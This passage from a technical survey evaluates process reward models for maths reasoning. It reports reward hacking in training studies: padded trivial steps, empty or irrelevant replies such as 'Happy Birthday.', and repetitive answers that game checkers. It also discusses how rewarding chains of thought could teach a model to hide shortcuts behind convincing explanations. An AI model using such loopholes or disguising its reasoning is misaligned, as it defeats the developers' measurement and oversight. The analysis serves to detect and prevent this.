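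| Solution | Steps | Answer | Strict judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 71, 71 × 2 = 162 | right | 0.01 |
| B | 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81, 81 × 2 = 152 | wrong | 0.09 |
| C | 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81, 81 × 2 = 162 | right | 0.86 |

If the model had written only A and B, the strict judge would choose B, which has the wrong answer, while a lenient judge that overlooked A's errors would choose A, which has the right one. With C available, the strict judge chooses C but gets no more credit than a judge that chooses A. Recognising the errors in A can therefore lower a judge's selection accuracy but never raise it. Finding errors does help when it reveals a wrong answer, as in B, so the two tests don't always conflict.

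Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of training labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of them. For the selection test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions per problem. The table gives the average accuracy over seven test sets.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy of chosen answers | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, the team's own data | 65.9% | 40.1 |
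| A language model checking each step | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The first three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. This is weak evidence that the tests conflict in general, because the three selection scores are within one point of each other and the PRM in the last row did worst on both tests. None of the four matched a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

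A judge can get much better at finding errors with little change in selection accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in an average of 3.8% of these solutions across the four subsets, while the one trained on human labels averaged 38.2%. Their selection accuracy differed by only 0.6 points.

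For two larger models, the selection results did not reveal that one was far better at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. It chose the right answer 68.9% of the time, almost as often as the PRM of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, at 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where the outcome model had to score each successive part of a solution, it reached 38.9, compared with the PRM's 78.3.

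### How a PRM can end up judging the answer

When a program multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest score has the most influence on the result. Zhang and colleagues found that for four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were often judging the answer more than the reasoning. The share was much lower for the team's own released PRMs.

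Zhang and colleagues attribute this drift to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection. This cause is less certain than the drift itself, because they compared finished PRMs and didn't follow any one PRM as its developers tuned it. Training labels could also produce the drift. When labels come from sampled continuations, the last step's label depends almost entirely on whether the answer is right, since little or nothing is left to continue.

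The method for combining step scores also matters. A PRM trained on sampled continuations estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is 0.5 after each of four steps, the product of the scores is 0.06, although the solution's chance of success is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for such PRMs, and the product or minimum for those trained on labels from people or language models.

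Their detailed results don't fully support this rule. For Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow PRMs, all trained on sampled continuations, the last score was never the best of the three options when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, the last score gave 63.1% and the product 64.9%, a wider gap than the one between most of the older PRMs they compared. Trying all three options on a separate set of problems is safer.

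Recent studies combine step scores into an answer score in different ways, so their selection results are hard to compare. *SCAN* (2025) takes the minimum, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the final step's score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores for some PRMs and takes the minimum for others, following the papers that introduced those PRMs.

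### Evidence of a link

Zhang and colleagues ran 11 PRMs, including the two they released, on both tests. Based on their published averages, Somers' D between ProcessBench F1 and selection accuracy is about 0.45, which is borderline statistically significant. Most of this association comes from the two PRMs they released, because those ranked first and second on both tests. Without them, D is about 0.17.

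Those two were also the only ones of the 11 PRMs to beat the majority vote. Their developers kept a training example only if sampled continuations and a language model placed the first error at the same step. Better labels may therefore improve both skills, though a higher score on one test doesn't guarantee a higher score on the other.

Training on final-answer labels can also improve selection. In the 2026 study of reasoning state propagation, CRM, an earlier reward model, chose the right answer 72.1% of the time, averaged over six models that wrote solutions to MATH500 problems. Training it on answer labels as well raised this to 73.4%. The study's own PRM reached 74.4%, slightly outperforming Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more step labels.

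A PRM can also guide a model as it writes a solution. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose eight versions of each next step, and the PRM chose which one to keep. The three PRMs they tested ranked in the same order in this search as on ProcessBench, but the differences between them were small compared with the large differences on ProcessBench.

| PRM | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy with guided search |
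|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 66.6% |

One reason may be that a correct step doesn't always help reach the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that estimates of future success could work better for a search, or that the search should be able to go back and try another step.

There is less evidence about whether a better step judge would train a better model. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports scores of 57.5 on ProcessBench and 65.3 on PRMBench for a PRM intended for use in training, but results for one PRM aren't enough to tell.

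### ReCEval's early selection test

Selection tests are older than these benchmarks. In 2023, Prasad and colleagues had FLAN T5-XXL, a fairly weak model, write 20 chains for each GSM8K problem. They ranked the chains on each metric, added up each chain's ranks, and kept the chain with the lowest total.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain, always taking the most probable next token | 17.3% |
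| ROSCOE, similarity and alignment metrics | 17.8% |
| ROSCOE, repetition metrics | 18.6% |
| ROSCOE, contradiction checks | 19.0% |
| ReCEval, informativeness | 18.7% |
| ReCEval, correctness | 19.6% |
| ReCEval, both | 20.5% |

The combined result suggests that correctness and informativeness both contribute. But if Prasad and colleagues used the full test set of 1,319 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, so ReCEval's lead over ROSCOE is uncertain. They also didn't compare either method with a majority vote among the 20 answers, which requires no metric.

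### Is selection accuracy what matters?

Selection accuracy measures what matters to someone who uses a judge to choose answers, and they can test it on their own problems with the model they plan to use. Step benchmarks also require skills that selection doesn't. On ProcessBench, a judge gets no credit for placing an error one step too late, but this may not affect which answer it chooses. Selection only requires the judge to rank solutions to the same problem, so its scores don't have to be comparable across problems. Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating reward models with selection, search or training tests that match the intended use.

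Scoring steps can also help select better answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each MATH problem. A process reward model chose the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model.

However, a selection test gives no credit for noticing a false step behind a right answer, even though catching such steps is one of the main reasons to use a step judge. This matters when people will read the solution, learn from it or reuse part of it, and most of all when the solution is a proof. Zhang and colleagues recommend supplementing selection tests with a test of error localisation, such as ProcessBench, or with a guided search, which depends more on the individual steps but takes more compute.

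Checking the steps of the solutions a judge chooses is a direct way to combine the two concerns. Liu and colleagues describe an early experiment on GSM8K in which an outcome reward model and a PRM chose solutions with similar rates of wrong answers, 14.8% and 14.1%. The rates of step errors differed more in relative terms, at 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the PRM.

### Matching the check to the purpose

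The accuracy of a selection method should be compared with at least three reference points, which are the accuracy of a random pick, the accuracy of a majority vote, and the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples. In the guided search experiment, a single answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 57.4% of the time, and at least one of eight was right for 72.8% of problems. Perfect selection could therefore add 15.4 points. A majority vote gained 5.1 points (33% of the possible gain), and the outcome reward model gained 9.1 (59%).

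Detecting a small difference between judges also requires a large test set. Suppose two judges choose among the same solutions to 500 problems, and on 30 of those problems only one judge picks a correct solution. If the first judge is right on 20 of the 30 and the second on the other 10, the first leads by 2 percentage points. Two equally good judges would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time.

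| Purpose | Main check | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer when only the answer matters | selection accuracy on similar problems, using the same model | a random pick and a majority vote |
| Choose a solution that someone will read or reuse | share of chosen solutions with a right answer and no faulty step | an outcome reward model |
| Find errors for someone to repair | error localisation on expert-labelled chains | a second expert |
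| Guide a model as it writes | accuracy of the finished solutions | best-of-N selection with the same amount of computing |

The second check requires expert labels, but not for every solution. To compare two judges, the experts can skip any problem where both judges chose the same solution or both chose a wrong answer.

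## Checking what happens when a score is optimised

The tests described so far use chains from a model that was not trained against the judge. When a score becomes a training reward, the model learns to write chains that score higher, which it can do with or without reasoning better. Some of the ways to raise the score without better reasoning are visible in the formulas.

### What the formulas allow

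A chain can get full marks on ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step by copying the problem. If a model responded to the pen problem by repeating its three sentences, each step would exactly match a sentence of the problem. The highest cosine for each step would be 1, so the score would be (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Info-Step would also be 1, because each sentence of the problem would have an exact match in the chain, and Info-Chain would be 1 because the two texts would be the same. Training a better embedding wouldn't help, since identical sentences get identical embeddings. In the earlier example, a chain that tried to solve the problem scored only 0.78 on Faithfulness-Step.

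ReCEval's information gain can reward a wrong answer more than a right one because it measures support for whatever answer the chain reaches. In the earlier example, a one-step chain that raised the probability of the wrong answer, 142, from 0.05 to 0.99 gained 4.3 bits. Raising the right answer, 162, from 0.10 to 0.99 would gain 3.3 bits. The wrong answer scores higher because it was less likely at the start, so training on this score alone would favour surprising answers.

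A chain that contains no claims can't contradict anything, so "Let's think about this carefully" should score well on the contradiction checks in both sets of metrics.

These are deductions from the formulas, not experimental results. None of the training experiments described below used ROSCOE or ReCEval as the reward, so they don't show how easily a model would find these loopholes.

### How the combining rule changes the reward

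A developer who trains a model against a PRM has to choose how to combine the PRM's step scores. Suppose the PRM scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The model could add ten trivial steps that score 0.95 each, such as "Now let's continue." It could also replace the whole solution with one such step.

| Combining rule | Original four steps | With ten trivial steps added | One trivial step alone |
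|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 13.0 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.929 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

Padding greatly increases the sum, leaves the minimum unchanged and lowers the product. But under every rule except the sum, the single trivial step scores at least as high as either longer chain.

The product also penalises long chains that are sound. Twenty steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, so a model could raise its reward by writing the whole solution as one step. A model could also leave out its weakest step. Dropping the step scored 0.8 raises the minimum to 0.9 and the product to 0.73, even if the solution needs that step.

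### Padding under a summed reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a summed reward leads to padding. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version only for right answers, and another for right answers plus the sum of its PRM scores.

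The second model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, but it never worked out the pattern. Later steps were single words or an emoji, and scored as low as 0.12. Even these raised the total score, which reached 146, compared with 5 for a right answer.

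Gao and colleagues tested two ways to remove the benefit of padding. One, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.85, the four scores in the example become 0, −0.05, 0 and 0, and each trivial step scoring 0.95 adds 0. No chain can score above 0, so the incentive to solve the problem has to come from the reward for right answers.

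The other method, called Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. The four scores become 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's original score. The total always equals that score, however many steps follow.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

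| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and clipped PRM scores | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell further in later passes. The two methods prevent this collapse, but the gain over rewarding right answers alone is only 0.9 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points for 5,000 test problems. The evidence for a real gain is somewhat stronger across all six models in the study, where combining both methods with the answer reward beat the answer reward alone on every measure but one.

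Simpler fixes were less reliable. On artificially padded solutions, a fixed penalty for each step and a reward divided by length both scored some padded versions higher than the original.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model, describes how its developers avoided the problem by using no trained reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or for whole solutions. They had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up would also have been expensive. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study that reconstructs how research projects developed, the DeepSeek-R1 developers had tried PRMs early on but gave up, partly because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and their correctness was hard to judge.

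The developers of DeepSeek-R1 instead rewarded right answers and a required format. With these rewards alone, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so large gains are possible without scoring steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning than in selecting answers, and that outcome rewards sometimes work better.

### Rewarding the worst step

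*Stop Summation* traces much of the problem to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Normally, a step's credit is its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. The paper's method, PURE, instead finds the step with the lowest score and uses that score as the credit for every step up to and including it. Later steps get zero credit.

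The paper's example is a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. The PRM's scores run from −1 to 1, and the table leaves out the adjustments that compare a solution with others.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
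| 3. Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4. Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. Solving, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training encourages all the planning steps and discourages all the solving steps, so the model learns to plan without attempting the problem. PURE discourages every step of this failed solution, and discourages the first error most strongly.

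PURE computes the credit in the table as a weighted sum that approximates the minimum by giving low scores more weight. A setting controls how close the approximation is. Even with the closer approximation used in training, padding can still raise the credit slightly. For the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.85, and adding ten trivial steps at 0.95 raises it to 0.90. The effect almost disappears when one step scores much lower than the rest.

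The summed reward collapsed at step 25 of training. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30 on five mathematics test sets, down from 39.5 at the start. PURE did much better. One of the five sets, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so the table also shows the averages without it.

| Training reward | Average of five sets | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 | 37.5 |
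| Right answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| PURE, PRM scores only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| PURE, with answer rewards on 10% of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

*Stop Summation* emphasises its score of 53.3, but most of that lead comes from nine extra correct answers on AMC23. For the two other models tested, the version with some answer rewards still led by more than 2 points when AMC23 is excluded. Using answer rewards on a small share of the problems therefore seems to help, but by less than the headline score suggests. The clearer benefit is speed, since the versions with PRM scores matched the accuracy of training on answers alone in about 30% as many training steps.

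With PRM scores alone, PURE only delayed reward hacking. At about step 270, the PRM reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The published scores come from the best saved version of each model, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know which version that was.

At this point, the model began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM gave these high scores because it scores each step without access to later ones, so its scores couldn't reflect the lack of a solution. In another variant, the model wrote its entire response as one very long step because the baseline subtracted more reward from responses with more steps.

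*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found the same two outcomes. A PRM trained on human labels led to empty or nonsensical responses. One trained without human labels took much longer to fail, but then led to responses that stopped after one step. Training a further PRM on the second PRM's labels removed the trivial responses, but the model then put its full solution into one long step, so the PRM could no longer judge the steps separately.

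Answer rewards can fail too. One run of PURE used answer rewards on some problems and gave the PRM scores double weight. At training step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach right answers. The answer checker gave them full marks, and training collapsed by step 365. Withholding the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed.

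### High rewards with almost no right answers

Before using PRMs in training, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied how they respond to harmless and harmful changes to solutions from ProcessBench. They measured the average change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score was the lowest step score for Qwen's PRM and the last step's score for Skywork's.

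| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Replace the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

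Neither PRM's scores changed much when the style of a solution changed. Both were much less consistent about logic, and on average a solution kept most of its score even when it answered a different question. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalised these mismatched solutions while Qwen's largely failed to. The averages suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which PRM handled the mismatches better.

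They conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than check reasoning. This seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched. It is also debatable whether some of the changes are errors. One adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a solution, which may do no harm if later steps never use the assumption.

An automated search for text that inflates scores worked well against a smaller Skywork PRM but had little or no success against the two PRMs in the table.

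Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with PRM scores as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the minimum step score was high.

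Researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, keeping the mathematics the same, to find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Model after training | 0.641 |
| Model after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Accuracy stayed near zero, so the other 57% may not come from better reasoning. Some of it could come from content that looks relevant but doesn't help.

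Rewording had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores on ordinary solutions by an average of only 0.02. The comparison isn't exact because the PRMs differ in size, but it suggests that a test on ordinary solutions can miss a PRM's sensitivity to style, which may become apparent only when training pushes a model toward the styles the PRM scores highly.

The experiment used a weak model on very hard problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward through correct solutions. *Stop Summation* used stronger models and a more varied set of about 8,000 problems, and accuracy improved for a long time before the hacking began. A model probably starts to exploit a PRM sooner when the problems are too hard for it. This matters because developers most want partial credit on the hardest problems.

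### Other remedies

A developer can grant process rewards only when the final answer is right, as in Posterior-GRPO, a method listed by Liu and colleagues. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the program sums the earlier step scores. Without the condition, a padded wrong solution earns 13.0, while a four-step right one earns 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. With the condition, the wrong solution earns nothing, but padding the right one still raises its reward from 4.5 to 14.0. The condition should therefore be used with a combining rule that doesn't reward padding.

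The condition also removes any reward for partial progress. On a hard problem, many batches of solutions will contain no right answer, and the model will learn nothing from them. In the remaining batches, the PRM has to distinguish good reasoning from bad among solutions with right answers. A step judge is most useful here, but some PRMs rarely find the faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

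Another approach is to train the PRM on errors designed to deceive it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other, one as a generator and the other as the PRM. The generator changes a correct step into a wrong one. It gets 1 point if the PRM accepts the wrong step, 0 if the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the changed step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 1 for each wrong one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors.

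Juneja and colleagues report that the resulting PRM raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the best rival PRM when it guided other models through mathematics problems. On problems unlike its training data, the gain was 5.3 points. The average may be too high because the reported lead for Gemma-3-27B is 12.6 points, while the scores on the individual test sets imply a lead of only about 2. For the other three models in the main results, the lead over the best rival was 1.3 to 2.7 points.

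These results come from guiding models that were already trained, so they don't show how the PRM would perform as a training reward. The generator learns to write false steps that look true, whereas the models in the experiments above exploited PRMs with empty or unnecessary steps. This training may not teach a PRM to reject "Happy Birthday.", since it isn't a false step. A program checks whether a changed step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution, so it could mislabel a valid alternative.

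The choice of what to reward matters as well. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. They screened possible measures of a chain before training and chose two that seemed harder to raise by writing more or by hedging. Coverage is the share of the observed details that the chain addresses. Direction is 1 if the chain reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it does both. A language model judges both, and the reward is their average with correctness:

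reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

Training with this reward raised accuracy on 11 unseen tasks by an average of 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over training on correctness alone. Coverage and direction improved too, but that is weak evidence of better reasoning because the training rewarded them directly. Stronger evidence is that five measures it didn't reward also improved, including how often a model considered alternatives and ruled out rival explanations.

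Each part of the reward has a maximum of 1, so padding can't raise it without limit. However, a wrong answer with full marks for coverage and direction scores 0.67, while a right answer with no marks for either scores 0.33. A model that can't find the right explanation can still earn most of the reward by mentioning every detail in the approved order. Salimi and colleagues didn't see accuracy fall, but it might in a longer run or on harder problems. If correctness had more than half of the weight, a right answer would always earn more than a wrong one.

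Kim and Yang used their argument score, TRACE, as a training reward on GSM8K. They report a 9.9% improvement over the original model, a larger gain than with an accuracy reward alone. But a wrong answer can get a full TRACE score. TRACE also penalises self-checking, so a model could raise its score by not writing out its checks. This might do little harm on grade-school problems, but on harder ones it could remove the corrections that lead to the right answer.

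### Whether to reward the chain at all

Rewarding reasoning chains risks reward hacking and may also limit performance. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that imposing human patterns of reasoning may prevent a model from discovering better ones.

The more serious objection is that rewarding a chain can make it less useful as evidence. People read chains to find out whether a model guessed, cheated or misunderstood its task. Suppose a model writes "I'll assume this formula and check a few cases", and a judge penalises the shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by deriving the formula properly, or by using the same shortcut and writing a more convincing explanation. If the judge can't tell the two apart, training may produce the second, and people reading the chain would no longer see that the model took a shortcut.

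OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides the reasoning chain from automated graders. A grader without access to the chain can't directly reward a model for making the chain look better. Training may still change the chain, but only through the chain's effect on the output the grader receives.

If rewarding right answers kept chains informative, leaving the chains alone would be a good policy. To test whether it does, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) introduced two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

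Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is how much the model's answer depends on its chain. A program cuts off the chain after each token, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability pₖ of the answer it gave originally. It compares each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows the more they differ. A CIR near 0 means the model would have given much the same answer without the chain.

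Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone could recover an answer from the chain alone. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the chain, then has another model answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. On the tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly, without a chain, worked about as well or better. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

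Yu and colleagues then added rewards for CIR and SR. Both measures improved, and accuracy matched that from rewarding right answers alone. A small amount of training on good example chains before the reinforcement learning also helped.

The results show that hiding the chain from the grader isn't enough to make the chain informative. They are weaker evidence that outcome rewards damage useful chains. On many of these tasks, the model didn't need a chain, so a low CIR may correctly indicate that it solved them directly. The main results also come from a small model. For a larger model that needs its chain to solve hard problems, the results may be closer to those on the tasks with large gains.

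The new measures also have loopholes. SR checks only whether two answers agree, so a clear argument for 142 in the pen problem would get full marks. A model could also keep the answer in its chain by spelling it out as "one hundred and sixty-two", which a program that deletes "162" would miss. A model could score higher on CIR by appearing undecided until the last few words, so rewarding CIR might teach it to delay its answer rather than use its chain.

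SR and CIR also differ in how they fit with the practice of hiding chains. SR requires another model to read the chain, so rewarding SR creates the pressure on wording described in the objection. CIR uses only the trained model's own probabilities, so the objection applies to it less directly.

How much the objection matters depends on what people use the chain for. If they need it to detect misconduct, the case for leaving it out of the reward is strong, because they can't easily tell an honest chain from one trained to look honest. If they need a solution they can check, such as a proof, the written argument is part of the product, and rewarding its quality makes more sense. A developer who wants both could leave the chain unrewarded and have the model write a separate solution for a judge to score.

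### Signs to watch in training

The most useful check is to compare the training reward with accuracy on problems with known answers that are not used in training. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) plots this comparison for a model that carries out multi-step tasks. The PRM reward kept rising throughout training, while the success rate peaked and then fell, so someone who looked only at the reward would have continued training well past the best version.

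Other signs of reward hacking are visible without an answer key. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists among the common forms very short steps, meaningless repetition and reasoning that never solves the problem. Counting the steps and measuring their length can reveal much of this.

| Sign | Likely cause | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | the model is exploiting the PRM | *Stop Summation*, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Tiwari and colleagues |
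| The number of steps rises quickly | padding | Gao and colleagues |
| The number of steps falls toward one or zero | empty answers, or a whole solution in one step | *Stop Summation*, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* |
| Solutions with right answers become repetitive or reach the length limit | the answer checker is rewarding repetition | *Stop Summation* |
| Different problems get nearly the same response | the model has found a safe template | Tiwari and colleagues |
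| Rewording the solutions lowers their scores | the PRM is rewarding style | Tiwari and colleagues |

None of these signs would reveal a model that writes solutions of normal length with right answers and errors that are increasingly well hidden. Finding these errors requires experts to label a few dozen chains from before training and a few dozen from after, without knowing which are which. If the PRM's scores have risen but the experts find as many faulty steps as before, the reward has stopped measuring what the developer wanted. A drop in Somers' D between the scores and the experts' labels would be another warning.

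The automatic checks should run at every training step because training can collapse very quickly. In *Stop Summation*, the first repetitive solutions with right answers appeared only four steps before training collapsed, and the program saved a copy of the model only every 50 steps.
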